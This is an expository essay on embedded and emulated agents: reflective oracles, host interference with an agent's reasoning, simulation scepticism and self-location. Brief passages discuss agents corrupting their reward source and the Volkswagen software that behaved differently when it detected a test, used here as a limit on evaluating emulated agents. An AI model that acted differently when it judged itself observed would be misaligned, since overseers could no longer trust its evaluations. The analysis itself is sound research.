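An agent that is part of the world it reasons about must be able to consider other agents as powerful as itself, including copies. AIXI can't, because it considers only computable environments and any agent as powerful as AIXI is uncomputable. Giving AIXI's hypotheses access to an ordinary halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it would then need a stronger oracle to evaluate them, and they still couldn't include an agent as powerful as AIXI.

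*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids a hierarchy of oracles by defining a single oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult it. Each question asks whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

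The oracle's freedom to randomise prevents the usual contradiction. Let R be a machine that asks the oracle whether R itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability q, R outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is greater than ½, the oracle must always say yes. Then q = 1 and R never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
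- If 1 − q is less than ½, the oracle must always say no. Then q = 0 and R always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly ½, the oracle may toss a fair coin, which gives q = ½ as required.

The last case is a fixed point because the oracle's behaviour causes exactly the behaviour in R that permits it. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all machines at once. The oracle reveals that R's two outputs are equally likely, but never which one R will produce on a given run.

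The same mechanism handles two agents that reason about each other, without special treatment for either, because each is part of the other's environment. In the game of matching pennies, Ann wins if two coins show the same side and Bob wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to show. If Bob favoured heads, Ann would always show heads, and Bob would then always show tails. The only consistent outcome is that both show heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

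Game theorists had already encountered this regress. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn by Bayesian updating come to predict each other in a repeated game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. But a class of strategies large enough to be interesting tends to exclude the best responses to beliefs about that class. For example, the best response to a mixture of all computable strategies may not be computable. For two decades researchers mostly proved that various solutions were impossible.

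Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein announced a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth problem in 2016, based on reflective oracles. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor found that the earlier paper did not correctly state and prove a solution to the original problem, and they provided one. Their class of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known repeated game, the players' behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The same happens in an unknown computable game if each player uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as though it were true.

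These strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that get as close as one likes to the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can guess "never halts" while it runs a machine and switch to "halts" if the machine stops. The guess is eventually right, but if the machine never halts, one can never be sure. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach because a program of this sort can approximate it. They think its main limitation is that the agent itself still has unlimited computing power.

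The agents also have to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers must each keep left or right. One reflective oracle can make both keep left, and another can make both keep right, since each choice is consistent. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they might crash. An agent run by a host would have to trust that the oracle's answers arrive unaltered and that all the other agents receive answers from the same oracle.

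### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with joint prediction. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies how the agent itself and everything else behave and learn. The agent predicts both its own future actions and its percepts, and improves both predictions with experience. This builds on Self-AIXI, an earlier design that plans only one step ahead. Self-AIXI evaluates an action by predicting what it would do afterwards and how much reward that would bring.

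Because a universe includes the agent, the agent's actions are again evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues defend this with the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and its copy must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In standard game theory, the agent should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. But if the agent is 95% confident that its copy will make the same choice, cooperating earns $2.85 on average and defecting earns $1.20.

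They also show that this connection follows from the preference for short programs. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use them twice. If that instruction is 10 bits long, a universe with the two copies starts out 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as one with the unrelated agents, other things being equal. They prove more generally that, under such a prior, an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

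Whether the agent should act on that information is a separate question. The same reasoning that leads the twins to cooperate led joint AIXI to press the green button, even though its choice had no influence on which universe it was in. Defenders of causal decision theory would say the twins' case is no different, because neither twin's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential reasoning. They prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, each agent's behaviour converges to a nearly best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how similar the agents are. Those beliefs could still be wrong about what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

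These agents can represent some kinds of interference. For example, an agent can include among its hypotheses a universe in which a host replaces its policy next Tuesday, and it can learn to expect this. But the agent computes its beliefs with the oracle, and the theory assumes that this computation works.

### Finite worlds

Most of these models need infinite computing power for at least part of their work. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes modeling the environment as finite instead, which removes some difficulties. In Orseau and Ring's model, for example, the programmers have to limit the length of the initial program because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. Hibbard points out that a finite environment makes this limit unnecessary. AIXI's weights would also become computable in principle, because a large enough computer can tell whether a program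 with limited memory halts.

But finiteness alone does not let the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. Suppose the agent considers every world that fits in m bits. If its predictor fit in slightly fewer than m bits, a program that computes each prediction and does the opposite would fit in m bits. That program would be one of the agent's hypotheses, and the contradiction that made AIXI uncomputable would return. The predictor therefore needs about m bits or more. This is a finite version of Demski and Garrabrant's complaint that dualistic models require the agent to be larger than its environment.

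A bounded agent can avoid this by considering only some of the worlds of a given size, or by using a rough model of itself. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* takes roughly the second approach. His agents learn models of how they calculate future value, and he uses these models in a proposal to keep agents from corrupting the source of their rewards.

| Model | Can the agent represent itself? | Can it represent corruption of its own computation? | Could a bounded machine run it? |
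|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No, only approximations | No | No |
| Joint AIXI | Its actions, but not how it selects them | Only as unexpected actions | No |
| Agent with rewritable code | Yes, as code stored in the world | Edits to the code, but not errors by the outside computer | No |
| Agent computed by its world | Yes, if its program includes a self-model | Yes, within the limits of that self-model | Yes, but finding the best program is another matter |
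| Reflective AIXI | Yes, as a machine with the same oracle | Not errors in the oracle | No, only approximations with unknown error |
| Embedded universal agent | Yes, including how it learns | Changes to its policy, but not errors in the oracle | No |
| Hibbard's finite agents | Yes, through a learned model | Corruption of its reward source | In principle, if the world model is small enough |

The model in which the world computes the agent is the closest match to an emulated agent, and a bounded machine could run such an agent. The agent's program could include the hypothesis that the host sometimes alters its calculations, and the agent could estimate how often this happens. But the host would also compute that estimate, so it could alter the estimate too. The models with outside computers and oracles avoid this difficulty only by assuming that part of the agent's reasoning happens where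 nothing in the world can affect it.

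## Which conclusions survive emulation?

A host can interfere with any part of an emulated agent's reasoning, but hosts differ in what they alter, and some conclusions hold up better than others. There are three main kinds of host. A faithful host carries out the agent's steps correctly and delivers the inputs that the machine the agent assumes it runs on would have received. A host that alters inputs also carries out the steps correctly, but feeds the agent false readings or messages. A host that alters internal states changes the agent's memory or program between steps.

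Some agents may have only ever existed in a simulated world. That world then counts as their surroundings, so a host is faithful if it accurately reports what happens there.

| Conclusions about | Faithful host | Host that alters inputs | Host that alters internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Valid proofs stay valid | Proofs the agent checks itself stand, but reports and random tests may mislead it | The agent may accept a falsehood, and every recheck may confirm it |
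| Its own program and state | As reliable as on a native machine | Reliable, except for what the agent learned through inputs | Program text, memories and readings of its state may all be false |
| Time and cost | Its count of guest steps is right, but host steps are unknown | Its count is right, but clocks may be wrong | Its count may be wrong too |
| The outside world | Mostly true of its surroundings, but it can't tell whether it has a host | False wherever the inputs mislead it | Unreliable even when the inputs are accurate |

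### Mathematics

A proof is valid if each line follows from earlier lines by the rules, regardless of which machine wrote them. A faithful host reproduces every step the agent would have taken natively, so emulation doesn't introduce errors into a proof or correct those already there.

False inputs do little damage to mathematics that the agent can check itself. Suppose the host forges a message containing a "proof" that 17 × 19 = 313. If the agent's own steps still run correctly, it can check the proof line by line and find the error without knowing anything about the sender. The agent is more vulnerable to inputs it takes on trust, such as a report that a colleague has found a proof, or the random vector in Freivalds's test.

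A host that alters internal states can make the agent accept the false product. The agent multiplies 17 by 19, gets 323, and compares this with 313. The host overwrites the result of the comparison, changing "different" to "equal". The agent then checks the remainders after division by 9. Since 17 leaves 8 and 19 leaves 1, the product should leave 8, but 313 leaves 7. The host overwrites this comparison too. It can do the same when the agent adds up nineteen 17s, because it runs every recheck.

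Repeating a check normally helps because the errors are independent. If each recheck had a 1% chance of missing a wrong product, all three would miss it only once in a million times. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the host overwrites every comparison, a wrong product passes all three rechecks about once in 1,000 times, and a hundred more rechecks would barely change that.

The product of 17 and 19 is still 323. The host has damaged the agent's way of finding this out, and it may have to make further changes to hide the damage. The agent's memory holds both 323 and 313, so a later calculation could expose the contradiction unless the host alters that too.

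### Descartes's demon

René Descartes considered both kinds of interference in his *Meditations* of 1641. He first supposed that he was dreaming, which would make his beliefs about the room around him false. Arithmetic seemed safe, since two and three make five whether one is awake or asleep. He then imagined a God who made him go wrong whenever he added two and three, and later replaced this God with a powerful and malicious demon.

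In the brain-in-a-vat story, a computer supplies all of a brain's experiences. It gives the brain false inputs but needn't affect its reasoning, whereas Descartes's demon can corrupt both. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, calls the demon the more radical idea because all of one's conscious mental activity might be its creation. Wright adds that people usually treat the vat story as a modern example of the same idea.

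Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, similarly distinguishes simulation from "mind control", in which somebody directly changes a person's reasoning, memories or perceptions. Either can happen without the other. Simulation makes mind control easier, since code may be simpler to manipulate than a brain, but Chalmers argues that the doubt about reasoning comes from the mind control. He thinks this doubt is particularly hard to answer.

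The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out the usual sceptical argument for beliefs about the world. The same form works for arithmetic:

1. If the agent knows that 17 × 19 = 323, it knows that no demon is deceiving it about this.
2. The agent doesn't know that no demon is deceiving it.
3. Therefore, it doesn't know that 17 × 19 = 323.

Descartes tried to resolve doubts about his own reasoning by proving that God exists and would not deceive him. His critics replied that the proof relied on the reasoning he was doubting. An agent that rechecks its multiplication on a corrupt host has the same problem.

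Externalists about knowledge hold instead that whether someone knows something can depend on facts that the person can't verify. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a true belief can be knowledge if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer can prove that it is. A small child knows her mother's face without any theory of how vision works. Similarly, on this view, an agent with a competent program and a faithful host knows that 17 × 19 = 323, even though it can't prove that there is no demon.

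The main objection is that this doesn't help the agent decide what to believe. An agent with reliable arithmetic and an agent whose host has corrupted its arithmetic may have equally convincing records of their checks, and neither can tell which of the two it is. Each can conclude only that it knows the answer if its arithmetic is reliable.

It is also unclear which process has to be reliable. Suppose a host corrupts every multiplication that concerns payments, and these make up one in a million. The agent's multiplication is then 99.9999% reliable overall but always wrong about payments. A reliabilist needs a principled way to choose between these descriptions before applying the theory to a particular payment. The externalist reply undercuts the claim that the mere possibility of a demon destroys knowledge, but it doesn't give the agent a new way to check its results.

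### The agent's own program and state

Under a faithful host, the agent knows as much about itself as it would on a native machine. It can read its counter and compute its own text by Kleene's method, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit it the same way in both cases.

False inputs affect this knowledge only where the agent depends on them. If the agent learned its program by reading a file on an outside disk, the host may have sent it the text of a different program. The agent's predictions can also fail. For example, a routine that reads symbols until a zero arrives will finish on any normal input, but it runs forever if the host never sends a zero. The agent can safely conclude only that the routine will finish if a zero arrives.

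If the host alters the agent's state, some of the agent's conclusions can be true while others are false. Suppose the two-bit counter has reached 10, and the host sets it back to 01. If the agent then reads the counter correctly, it is right that the counter stands at 01 but wrong to infer that the counter has counted only one step. The host could also change the result of the reading, and the agent would then be wrong about the counter's current value too.

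Descartes thought that even a deceiving demon couldn't make "I exist" false whenever he thought it, because a demon can't deceive someone who isn't there. An emulated agent can hold a similar belief, that something is carrying out its steps. This belief is true whenever the agent thinks it, whatever the host has done to its memory. But the agent learns almost nothing about the host from it, and the host could replace the belief with its opposite.

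### Time and cost

The two-bit counter could count its own steps but not its host's. In *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability*, Wilson and colleagues show that a host can also make a hard problem look easy.

In a relative oracle, the guest has a special state that makes the host compute some function f of an input x. The host copies the answer onto the guest's tape before the guest's next step. Any computable function therefore takes one guest step and uses no more of the guest's tape than the answer does.

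Suppose the guest wants to recover passwords from their scrambled versions, and the only method is to try every possibility. For passwords of 10, 20, 30 and 40 bits, the host may have to try about a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion candidates. The guest measures one step for each password. If it judged by its own clock, it would conclude that long passwords are no harder to find than short ones.

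This can happen even if the host is perfectly faithful, because the machine the guest assumes it runs on may include such an instruction. The guest would then misjudge how much work the problem takes, even though it is right about its machine.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that a guest can be more powerful than its host. This holds only when time is measured by the guest's clock. The host does all the computation, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system gains no computing power. The method also covers only computable functions, so it can't give the guest a general solution to the halting problem.

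They compare the effect to special relativity and call the number of host steps per guest step a Lorentz factor, after the quantity that describes how much a moving clock slows down. The comparison is loose, because the emulation factor depends on what the guest requests rather than on relative speed, and only the guest's clock falls behind. In relativity, two observers in steady motion each measure the other's clock as slow.

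People studying a simulated universe could make the same mistake as the guest. Wilson and colleagues describe a non-quantum host that calculates the approximate quantum state of the whole universe between one tick and the next. Inhabitants who built a quantum computer would find that it solved some problems much faster than their other machines. They might infer that nature is quantum at the most fundamental level, although an ordinary Turing machine was computing their universe.

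A careful agent might avoid such conclusions by treating the answer to a query as something supplied from elsewhere, if it knows which of its operations are queries. But a chemist who watches a molecule settle into its lowest-energy shape doesn't know whether anything computed the shape, or how much computation that took.

An agent can rely more on theorems about running time than on measurements of it. If it proves that every Turing machine needs a huge number of steps to solve some problem, the theorem holds even if the agent's host returns the answer within one guest step. The time hierarchy theorem is an example of such a result.

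A host that alters inputs can give the agent false clock readings. The agent may then correctly count 1,000 steps but wrongly conclude that a second has passed. If the host alters internal states, it can also change the agent's step count.

### The world outside

Beliefs about the outside world seem the most exposed, since every input they rest on comes through the host. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that one version of this worry refutes itself. He imagined a brain that has always been in a vat. Automatic machinery that arose by cosmic chance gives it the stimulation a normal brain would receive. Its experiences are just like ours, so it seems we might be such brains.

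Putnam's argument rests on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The brain has never seen or touched a tree, or talked to anyone who has. Its word "tree" might refer to some feature of the program that produces its tree experiences, but it can't refer to trees. The same goes for its words "brain" and "vat", even though it is a brain in a vat, because it didn't acquire them from brains or vats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version of the argument:

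1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. Therefore, I have not always been a brain in a vat.

Someone who doesn't know whether they are in a vat may wonder how they know step 2. One reply is that every speaker can truly say it of their own word, even a brain in a vat, which would be speaking its own language. But if the sentence is true for every speaker in every situation, a speaker should also be able to rely on it while supposing that they are in a vat, which conflicts with step 1. Some defenders avoid this problem by starting from our ordinary scientific beliefs about brains instead of suspending them all.

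Even if Putnam's argument works, it may rule out only one description of the situation. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) replaces "brain in a vat" with "envatted", which applies to any thinking system that exchanges inputs and outputs with a computer simulation of a world. This general term doesn't get its meaning from a particular kind of object, so a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation could correctly use it to describe its own situation. "Host" is general in the same way, so Putnam's argument doesn't let an agent conclude that it has no host. Thomas Nagel objected that the argument leads to another kind of scepticism, because we might lack the concepts we would need to think the truth about ourselves.

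Chalmers accepts that he can't rule out a lifelong simulation, but he argues that most of his ordinary beliefs would be true in one. He divides the possibility into three claims: computation underlies physics, beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and our minds lie outside that world but interact with it. The third claim isn't needed for an agent whose mind is part of the simulation. If all three are true, tables still exist, but they consist of bits at a deep level. Quantum mechanics likewise changed our understanding of tables without showing that they don't exist.

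An inhabitant who thinks "I am in Tucson" can therefore be right even if the computer is in New York, because its word "Tucson" has always referred to the simulated city, and it is in that city. Its ordinary beliefs are true of the simulated world, though it may be wrong about deeper matters, such as whether anything is more basic than particles.

The main objection is that a simulation of a table isn't a table. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also underlie real physics, and that it doesn't matter why somebody built it. The philosopher Terry Horgan has a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He thinks experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that nothing in a simulation has the spatial properties we attribute to tables.

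Chalmers thinks that if digital properties play the role of space in a simulation, they make ordinary beliefs about size and distance true. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he compares space to colour. We experience an apple as coated in a simple, primitive redness, and physics found no such thing, but it is still true that apples are red. We also experience space as absolute, and relativity showed that it isn't, but a tall basketball player is still over six feet tall.

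Christopher Peacocke doubts that something counts as space just because it plays the role of space. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds that affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then behaves somewhat like a third dimension, but he argues that it isn't space. Chalmers replies that if pitch had always caused our own experience of a third dimension, we would say we had discovered what that dimension consists of. This seems right, though it depends on accepting that physics describes only the structure of things. An agent that rejects this view can predict its surroundings equally well, but it has to call its beliefs useful instead of true.

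Chalmers's conclusion also depends on how much the host simulates and for how long.

| Situation | Beliefs that are mostly true | Beliefs that are mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong simulation of a whole world | Ordinary beliefs of every kind | Some beliefs about the ultimate nature of things |
| Recent move into a simulation | Those formed before the move | Those formed since about present surroundings |
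| Agent and world created recently, with invented memories | Those about the present | Those about the past |
| Simulation of a small region | Those about nearby things | Those about distant things |
| Simulation without microscopic detail | Those about everyday objects | Those about atoms and particles |
| Random inputs with no cause | Almost none about the outside world | Nearly all about the outside world |

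A recent move into a simulation is the hardest case for both Putnam and Chalmers. Suppose that yesterday someone put Chalmers into a simulation of a trip to Las Vegas. He now believes that he is in a Las Vegas casino, but he is in a laboratory in Tucson. His words got their meanings from the real world, so "Las Vegas" still refers to the real city and his belief is false. His belief that he was born in Sydney remains true. Putnam's argument doesn't help either, because a brain put in a vat last night can still refer to brains and vats, so it can think correctly that it is in a vat.

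Some philosophers answer the worry that we might be brains in vats by saying that medicine can't yet keep a brain in a vat. This answer doesn't work for a program, because a host can move it into a simulation by copying a file. If a warehouse robot's program runs in a real warehouse until Monday, a host could run a copy of it with simulated cameras on Tuesday. When the copy concludes that the loading door is open, it means the real door, and it is wrong. After years in the simulated warehouse, "the loading door" might come to refer to the simulated door, perhaps without the agent ever noticing, and the same conclusion would then be true.

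Small simulations may require the host to do more than control inputs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that a host might simulate a single city and give people who leave it false memories when they return. Chalmers replies that detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco need a source, and that the obvious one is a detailed simulation of San Francisco and its people. The simulation would then no longer be small. A host could avoid this by editing the travellers' minds whenever they were about to notice a gap, but then it would be altering their internal states as well as their inputs.

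Perception may not settle whether there is a host. Peacocke argues that seeing a cube gives us evidence that an inhabitant of a simulation could not have, because it would have no real cube to see. Chalmers argues that this doesn't let us know that we are outside a simulation, at least if most beings with experiences like ours are inside one. The difficulty is similar to the one for reliabilism, in that the agent may have the evidence without being able to tell that it does.

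### Relying on an emulated agent from outside

Someone who runs an emulated agent is better able than the agent to judge its answers, because they can know whether the host is faithful and where the inputs come from. They still have to work out what each answer depends on.

Suppose the operator asks whether 8,051 is prime, and the agent answers that it equals 83 × 97. This answer depends only on the agent's program and the question, so a faithful host produces the same answer as a native run, and the operator can rely on both equally. The factors are the same even if the agent wrongly believes that it is in Tucson in 1999. The operator can also check the answer without trusting the program or the host, by multiplying 83 by 97 on a separate calculator. The agent can't do this, because any check it ran would require trusting its host.

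Suppose the operator asks whether it is raining, and the agent looks out of a simulated window and answers yes. If Chalmers is right, the answer is true of what the agent calls rain. But the operator can learn about the weather outside the simulation from this answer only if the simulated weather matches it, for instance because the host copies readings from a real weather station.

The operator can often turn an answer that depends on inputs into one that depends only on the program. Suppose an agent examines a simulated cable that breaks at 50 tonnes, halves that for safety, and reports a limit of 25 tonnes. The real cable breaks at 40 tonnes, so the report is wrong for it. But the operator can still conclude that if a cable breaks at 50 tonnes, the agent's rule gives a limit of 25. They can then measure the real cable and apply the same rule, which gives a limit of 20 tonnes.

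It isn't always obvious which answers depend on inputs. An agent's proof might use a lemma from a simulated textbook, or the agent might have learned its physics by observing a simplified world for years. Running the agent again with different inputs reveals a dependence if the answer changes. If it doesn't, other inputs might still change the answer, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every program whether any would.

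The agent's statements about the computing resources it uses need similar care. If the agent reports that a calculation took one step, an operator planning to run the calculation elsewhere should count the host's steps instead.

Predictions of the agent's behaviour are especially easy to misread. A faithful emulation shows what the agent does with the inputs it is given, but the agent may receive different inputs in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Even a perfectly faithful emulation of that software, given only the inputs from the test, would have shown the full controls running.

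## How should an agent weigh being an emulated copy?

Volkswagen's software could recognise a test by the signs it left, but a faithful host leaves none. No test the agent runs can therefore change its odds of having a faithful host versus no host. The agent still needs starting odds, and choosing them is a problem of self-location, or uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable situations or copies one is in.

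### Counting simulated people

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed counting people to get the odds. His simulation argument supposes that advanced civilisations could simulate their own ancestors in enough detail to make the simulated people conscious. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that run such simulations, N the average number that each of these runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. For every H unsimulated people there are then fNH simulated ones, so the simulated share is

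fNH / (fNH + H) = fN / (fN + 1).

Suppose only one civilisation in 1,000 runs simulations, but each of these runs a million. Then fN is 1,000, and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A million is modest by Bostrom's estimates. Thomas's *Simulation expectation* cites Bostrom's calculation that a planet-sized computer could simulate humankind's entire mental history using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

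Bostrom concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate people like us, almost none of the survivors choose to do so, or we are almost certainly simulated.

Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki corrected the argument in 2011. H cancels out of the formula only if the civilisations that run simulations had as many people in their early history as the others. Suppose the one civilisation in 1,000 that runs them had 100 million people in its early history, while the other 999 had 100 billion each. Its million simulations of that history contain 10¹⁴ people, about as many as ever lived unsimulated, so only about half of all people are simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two ways to repair the argument by adding assumptions.

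Even a correct share doesn't tell anyone how confident to be that they are simulated. For that, Bostrom used an indifference principle:

P(I am simulated | the simulated share is x) = x.

The principle applies to someone who has no other information about whether they are simulated. If they know that 99.9% of people with experiences like theirs are simulated, they should be 99.9% confident that they are too.

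### Objections to indifference

Weatherson (2003) points out in *Are You a Sim?* that specific information about oneself takes priority over population shares. Most people are right-handed, but someone who has just signed a letter with her left hand shouldn't conclude that she is probably right-handed. He also raises the possibility that seeing a real table gives a person evidence that no simulated person has, in which case the principle doesn't apply to that person.

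An emulated agent can't make much use of this reply. Suppose 1,000 faithfully emulated copies and one native original all run the same program and have the same trace. The program has to give the same answer in all 1,001 cases, so if it answers "I am the original", it is wrong in 1,000 of them. The original may have better evidence in Weatherson's sense, but the program can't respond to it.

Wolpert raises a mathematical difficulty with the assumption, made in many discussions, that all possible universes can be treated as equally likely. His framework contains a countably infinite number of universes, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no uniform probability distribution exists over such a set. The probabilities would have to add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero.

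Bostrom's principle doesn't directly require such a distribution. It divides probability equally among the people in one world, which is possible if their number is finite. But to use the principle, an agent also needs to know how likely its world is to have a high share of simulated people, and it can't find this out by assigning every world the same probability.

In an infinite world, the share of people who are simulated may have no definite value, because it depends on the order in which we list them and no order is obviously the right one. If there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, we can list them with 1,000 simulated people after each unsimulated one, which suggests a share of about 0.999. We can also list the same people with 1,000 unsimulated people after each simulated one, which suggests about 0.001.

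Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, gives minds unequal weights. He starts from the shortest program that generates a universe and then picks out one mind's state within it. A mind that takes more bits to pick out gets less weight, as a longer program does in AIXI. If there are S simulated minds and R real ones, with average weights s and r, the probability of being simulated is

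Ss / (Ss + Rr).

If there are 1,000 simulated minds for every real one and all minds get equal weight, the probability that we are simulated is about 99.9%, as Bostrom's argument implies. But if a simulated mind takes 20 more bits to specify than a real one, it gets about a millionth of the weight, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. Leuenberger therefore calls Bostrom's three options a false trilemma, because simulated minds could be very numerous without it being likely that we are among them.

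Nobody knows whether simulated minds take more or fewer bits to pick out than other minds, and no program can calculate the weights exactly. It is also unclear why an agent should be less likely to be a mind that is harder to describe. But Leuenberger shows that counting everyone equally is an extra assumption.

Thomas warns against assuming that the discovery of many simulations would raise the odds of being in one. It could lower them if, for example, few simulated worlds contain simulations of their own. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated worlds for every unsimulated one, and every unsimulated world eventually runs simulations. Simulating a world that runs its own simulations takes a lot of computing power, so only one simulated world in 10,000 runs any. Among worlds whose inhabitants discover simulations, there is then one simulated world for every ten unsimulated ones. Those inhabitants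 should be about 9% confident that they are simulated, even though nearly all worlds are.

### Which copy is the agent?

Under Wolpert's self-simulation lemma, a computer can work out the state of its own universe, including the people who run it. He claims that those people could not then use any test to determine whether they are running the computer or are inside it. He concludes that it is meaningless to ask which of the two is "really" them.

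The first claim follows from the identical-trace argument, at least while the two traces match. The second doesn't, because the original and the copy may have different futures. In Wolpert's definition, the computer calculates the state of the universe at a chosen time Δt and then stops, so the emulated people have no later states, while the people outside live on. Someone with plans for the day after Δt therefore has a reason to care whether they are the copy, even if they can't find out.

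McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate whether there is any such fact to find out. One of them is a realist, who holds that people live in a physical world that exists independently of them. The other defends Algorithmic Idealism, a theory on which a person at any moment is a pattern of information with no location in a world. The pattern determines everything about that person's future, including the chances of what comes next. In a simplified version, the pattern is a string of bits x, and the chance that the next bit is b is

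P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x).

Here P gives more weight to strings that short programs produce. A person whose memories fit simple physical laws will therefore probably have later experiences that fit those laws too. The formula doesn't mention copies, so the question of which copy the person is doesn't arise.

Suppose a host has decided to switch off its emulated guest at noon, and the guest's state contains no trace of the decision. On the idealist's view, the decision can't affect the guest's chances of what comes next. A realist would say those chances depend entirely on the decision. The idealist also accepts that nobody but the guest can directly check them.

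### Hypotheses that undermine their own evidence

Some hypotheses about one's own situation are problematic even before anyone assigns them a probability. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) examines an example from cosmology, the hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain, an observer that forms by chance from randomly moving particles. Such observers form extremely rarely, but a universe that lasts long enough will contain many of them.

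Carroll compares two universes, each as large as the part of ours that we can observe. Each contains at most about 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. He estimates that brains form by chance at a rate of roughly e^(−10⁶⁶), so small that the choice of units makes no difference. A universe that lasts 10¹⁸ seconds, about the present age of ours, would almost certainly contain no such brains. One that lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds would contain so many that ordinary observers would be a negligible minority. The leading cosmological model arguably describes a universe of the second kind.

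Some of these brains would have exactly our memories, including memories of telescopes and physics lectures. Carroll argues that a theory on which most observers like us are such brains can't be both true and justifiably believed:

1. We believe the theory because of astronomical observations.
2. According to the theory, most observers who remember making those observations formed by chance and never made them.
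3. If we accept the theory, we should therefore doubt that we made the observations.
4. We then have no reason to accept the theory.

Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable. His argument shows that nobody could hold the theory for good reasons, not that it is false.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out. Most brains that form by chance would have jumbled experiences. Suppose, for illustration, that one observer in 10¹² has orderly experiences if Boltzmann brains dominate, and one in ten does if they don't. Someone with orderly experiences who initially considered both possibilities equally likely should then put the probability that Boltzmann brains dominate at about 10⁻¹¹.

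This calculation treats oneself as a random draw from all observers, which is another indifference principle. Carroll considers only the observers who share our data exactly, and the theory still implies that nearly all of them formed by chance. Waiting to see whether the world stays orderly doesn't tell us whether we formed that way too, because a newly formed brain could also remember having waited.

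A faithful simulation doesn't undermine its inhabitants' evidence in the same way. The host carries out an agent's reasoning correctly, and the agent's memories record what happened in its surroundings. On Chalmers's view, most of the agent's beliefs about those surroundings are also true. An agent can therefore believe it is faithfully emulated without losing its reasons for trusting arithmetic or its own notes.

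But the simulation argument loses some of its support. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a large N come from the physics and computers of our own world. If we are simulated, the host's world may have different physics, and our computers may be no guide to how many simulations it can run. An ancestor simulation largely avoids this problem, because it copies the history of the world that runs it. For other kinds of simulation, an agent could keep revising its belief back and forth, because the more it believes the conclusion, the less reason it has to believe the premises that support it. It can avoid this by assigning probabilities to all the possibilities at the start, including hosts with unfamiliar physics, and then updating on its evidence as usual.

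A host that corrupts the agent's reasoning is much more like Carroll's case. Such a host might have altered the steps of any argument that it exists. The agent therefore can't stably believe in the host on the strength of that argument, though the host could still exist.

### Newcomb's problem

Wolpert doubts that a probability of being simulated means anything if no decision depends on it. A decision does depend on it in some problems, most famously Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

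An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, since its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Under evidential decision theory, it should take only the closed box, because agents who do so usually get $1 million.

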